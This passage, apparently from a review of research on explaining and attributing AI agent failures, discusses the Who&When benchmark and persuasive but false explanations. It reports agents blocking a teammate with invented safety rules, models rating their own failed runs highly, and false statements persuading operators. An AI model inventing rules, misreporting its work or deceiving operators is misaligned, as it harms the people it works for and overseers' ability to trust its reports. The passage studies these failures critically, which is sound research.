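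Model reconciliation as described so far also changes only the operator's understanding. If the robot's battery gauge is stuck and the true charge is 60 per cent, the robot's model needs correcting instead. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* proposes a method in which the operator takes a more active part by asking why the agent didn't do something else. The method turns that question into an extra condition on the plan.

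For example, the operator might ask why the robot doesn't identify the target first. The software makes a new plan that includes this step and finds that the robot would run out of power before reaching base, short by 3 per cent of a full charge. This answer shows the operator the consequence of their preferred choice and gives them a specific figure to challenge if their own display shows a fuller battery.

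### Which agent made the mistake?

Model reconciliation works best when software has a list of facts and a clear rule for choosing plans. A language-model agent usually has neither, so researchers try to explain its failures from logs. One part of this is attribution, which means identifying which team member and which step caused a failure.

Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows*, call a step a *decisive error* if the run failed but a different action at that step would have made it succeed. They study teams in which one agent assigns the others roles, such as strict checker. All the agents have similar general training, and a short role description may not override it, so an agent may choose what suits a general-purpose assistant instead of what its role requires.

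Ye and colleagues, citing Cemri and colleagues, describe agents that make minimal effort, pass on too little information or misinterpret their responsibilities. These labels help describe a failure but don't show that goals conflict. An agent may leave out a fact because its objective rewards short answers, or because it didn't realise a teammate needed it.

To measure attribution, Ye and colleagues used Who&When, a benchmark for finding the causes of failures in teams of language-model agents. A model examines the log of a failed run, either all at once or step by step, and names the responsible agent and the decisive step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models:

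| Model | Agent, log read all at once | Step, log read all at once | Agent, log read step by step | Step, log read step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues' trained model | 61 | 33 | 48 | 26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 25 | 46 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 31 | 33 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48 | 17 | 31 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13 | 8 | 21 | 17 |

Even the best result for steps was wrong two times out of three. An operator could use such an answer to decide where to start looking, but not whom to blame.

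The trained model's result is impressive because it is much smaller than most of the models it was compared with, but its lead is narrow. Most of the percentages fit a test set of 126 logs. If so, it beat the best other model by only two or three logs on three of the four measures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on the fourth, which was naming the step when the log was read one step at a time. Who&When was also one of the four benchmarks that supplied the trained model's training data, which may have given it an advantage. The general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

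### Does attribution help the agents?

Ye and colleagues also tested whether an explanation improves the team's work. In their method, *agentic evidence attribution*, a language model reads the log and produces the name of the failing agent, the decisive step and a suggested correction. The agents then receive this as additional evidence. The table shows how much different kinds of feedback reduced the error rate of a GPT-4o team, averaged over four benchmarks:

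| Feedback | Reduction in errors, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None, the team just tries again | 0.2 |
| A general comment | 1.3 |
| An explanation by GPT-4o itself | 0.5 |
| An explanation by the trained model | 7.1 |

The first two rows show that the improvement didn't come just from a second attempt or from receiving any comment at all. But more than half of the 7.1-point average improvement comes from a single 30-problem mathematics contest, where the team's score rose from 23 to 40 per cent, or five more correct answers. The paper also gives two different scores for the trained model on a data-analysis benchmark. With the lower one, the average improvement would be 6.1 points, which is still far ahead of the alternatives.

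Ye and colleagues use a result from information theory to explain why vague feedback does so little. Suppose an agent has M possible actions, each equally likely to be right, and its evidence contains I bits of information about which one is. Then

error rate ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M.

If the agent must choose among eight actions with no information about which is right, it will be wrong at least 67 per cent of the time. One bit of information, enough to rule out half of the actions, lowers this minimum to 33 per cent. A sensible-sounding comment such as "check your work carefully" may contain no information about which action is right.

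They also suggest a way to diagnose failures. If the explanation repairs a failed run, the agents were missing evidence, and if it doesn't, they more likely lacked ability. This diagnosis resembles the test of whether an operator still objects after learning the facts, but it leaves out goal conflict. An agent with all the necessary evidence and ability may still fail because it is pursuing a different goal. A team that relied on this diagnosis might pay for a more capable model when it should have changed the agent's instructions.

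Most attribution also happens after the failure. The logs in Who&When come from runs that had already failed, and Ye and colleagues' method has the model read the whole log at once. Attribution after the failure is good enough for a mathematics problem, which the agents can try again, but too late for an operator whose private data an agent has already published. During a run, the model would have only part of the log, and an agent's first few steps reveal little about whether it will fail.

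### Explanations that persuade without being true

An explanation can change someone's mind without being true. In the battery example, the operator needed two true facts before it made sense to them for the robot to leave at once, but one false statement would have been enough. If the software had falsely reported the charge as 7 per cent, the operator would have seen that this was below the 8 per cent they thought necessary and let the robot go. A search for the shortest persuasive explanation would therefore select the false statement over the two true facts.

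Chakraborti and colleagues explain an agent's plan through the differences between the agent's model and the listener's, which should keep the agent from inventing facts. But the explanation can only be as accurate as the agent's model, so a robot with a stuck battery gauge would still report the wrong charge.

The search-robot experiment shows how readily people accept an explanation they can't check. The experimenter triggered a simulated battery failure from another computer, but all 11 operators who saw the message accepted that the battery was failing. They had no reason to doubt it, but they might have believed a faulty robot's message just as readily. The experiment included no trial in which the operators should have kept control.

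This matters because an explanation that persuades people regardless of its truth helps only if the agent is usually right. Suppose the message raises the share of operators who give way from 33 to 91 per cent, as in the experiment, whether or not the robot should go home. If going home is right in a share *p* of cases, the share of correct decisions changes by

(2*p* − 1) × (0.91 − 0.33).

When *p* is 0.9, operators make the right decision 46 percentage points more often. When *p* is 0.5, the message makes no difference, and when *p* is 0.4, they make the right decision about 12 points less often. So researchers should also test explanations when the agent is wrong. A good explanation would make operators more likely to give way when the robot is right, and no more likely when it is wrong.

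People do follow wrong advice from machines, as they did in the virtual-reality drone task. But the AI in that task gave no reasons, so the result doesn't show whether an explanation would have helped people notice its mistakes or made the mistakes more convincing. An experiment could test this by giving the same advice with no explanation, a true one or a plausible false one.

Agents can also produce false explanations without anyone intending to deceive. In Volkova's drone simulation, agents sometimes justified blocking a teammate with safety rules that didn't exist. When Ye and colleagues had models assess their own teams' work, the models gave mostly high ratings even to failed runs. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the agent and its assessor sharing training, which leads the assessor to rationalise the mistake.

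Their separately trained model gave more varied ratings, but its training didn't fully reward truth either. Naming the right agent earned 40 per cent of the reward, rating the failure correctly 30 per cent, suggesting a non-trivial correction 20 per cent, and giving complete reasoning 10 per cent. No part of the reward depended on whether the reasoning was true, and none directly rewarded finding the right step. A detailed but wrong account could therefore still earn 30 per cent of the reward.

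Operators can protect themselves by checking the evidence against a source the agent doesn't control, such as a second battery sensor or a log the agent can't edit. They may not have time for this in an emergency, so designers would have to build the check into the system and show its result with the explanation.
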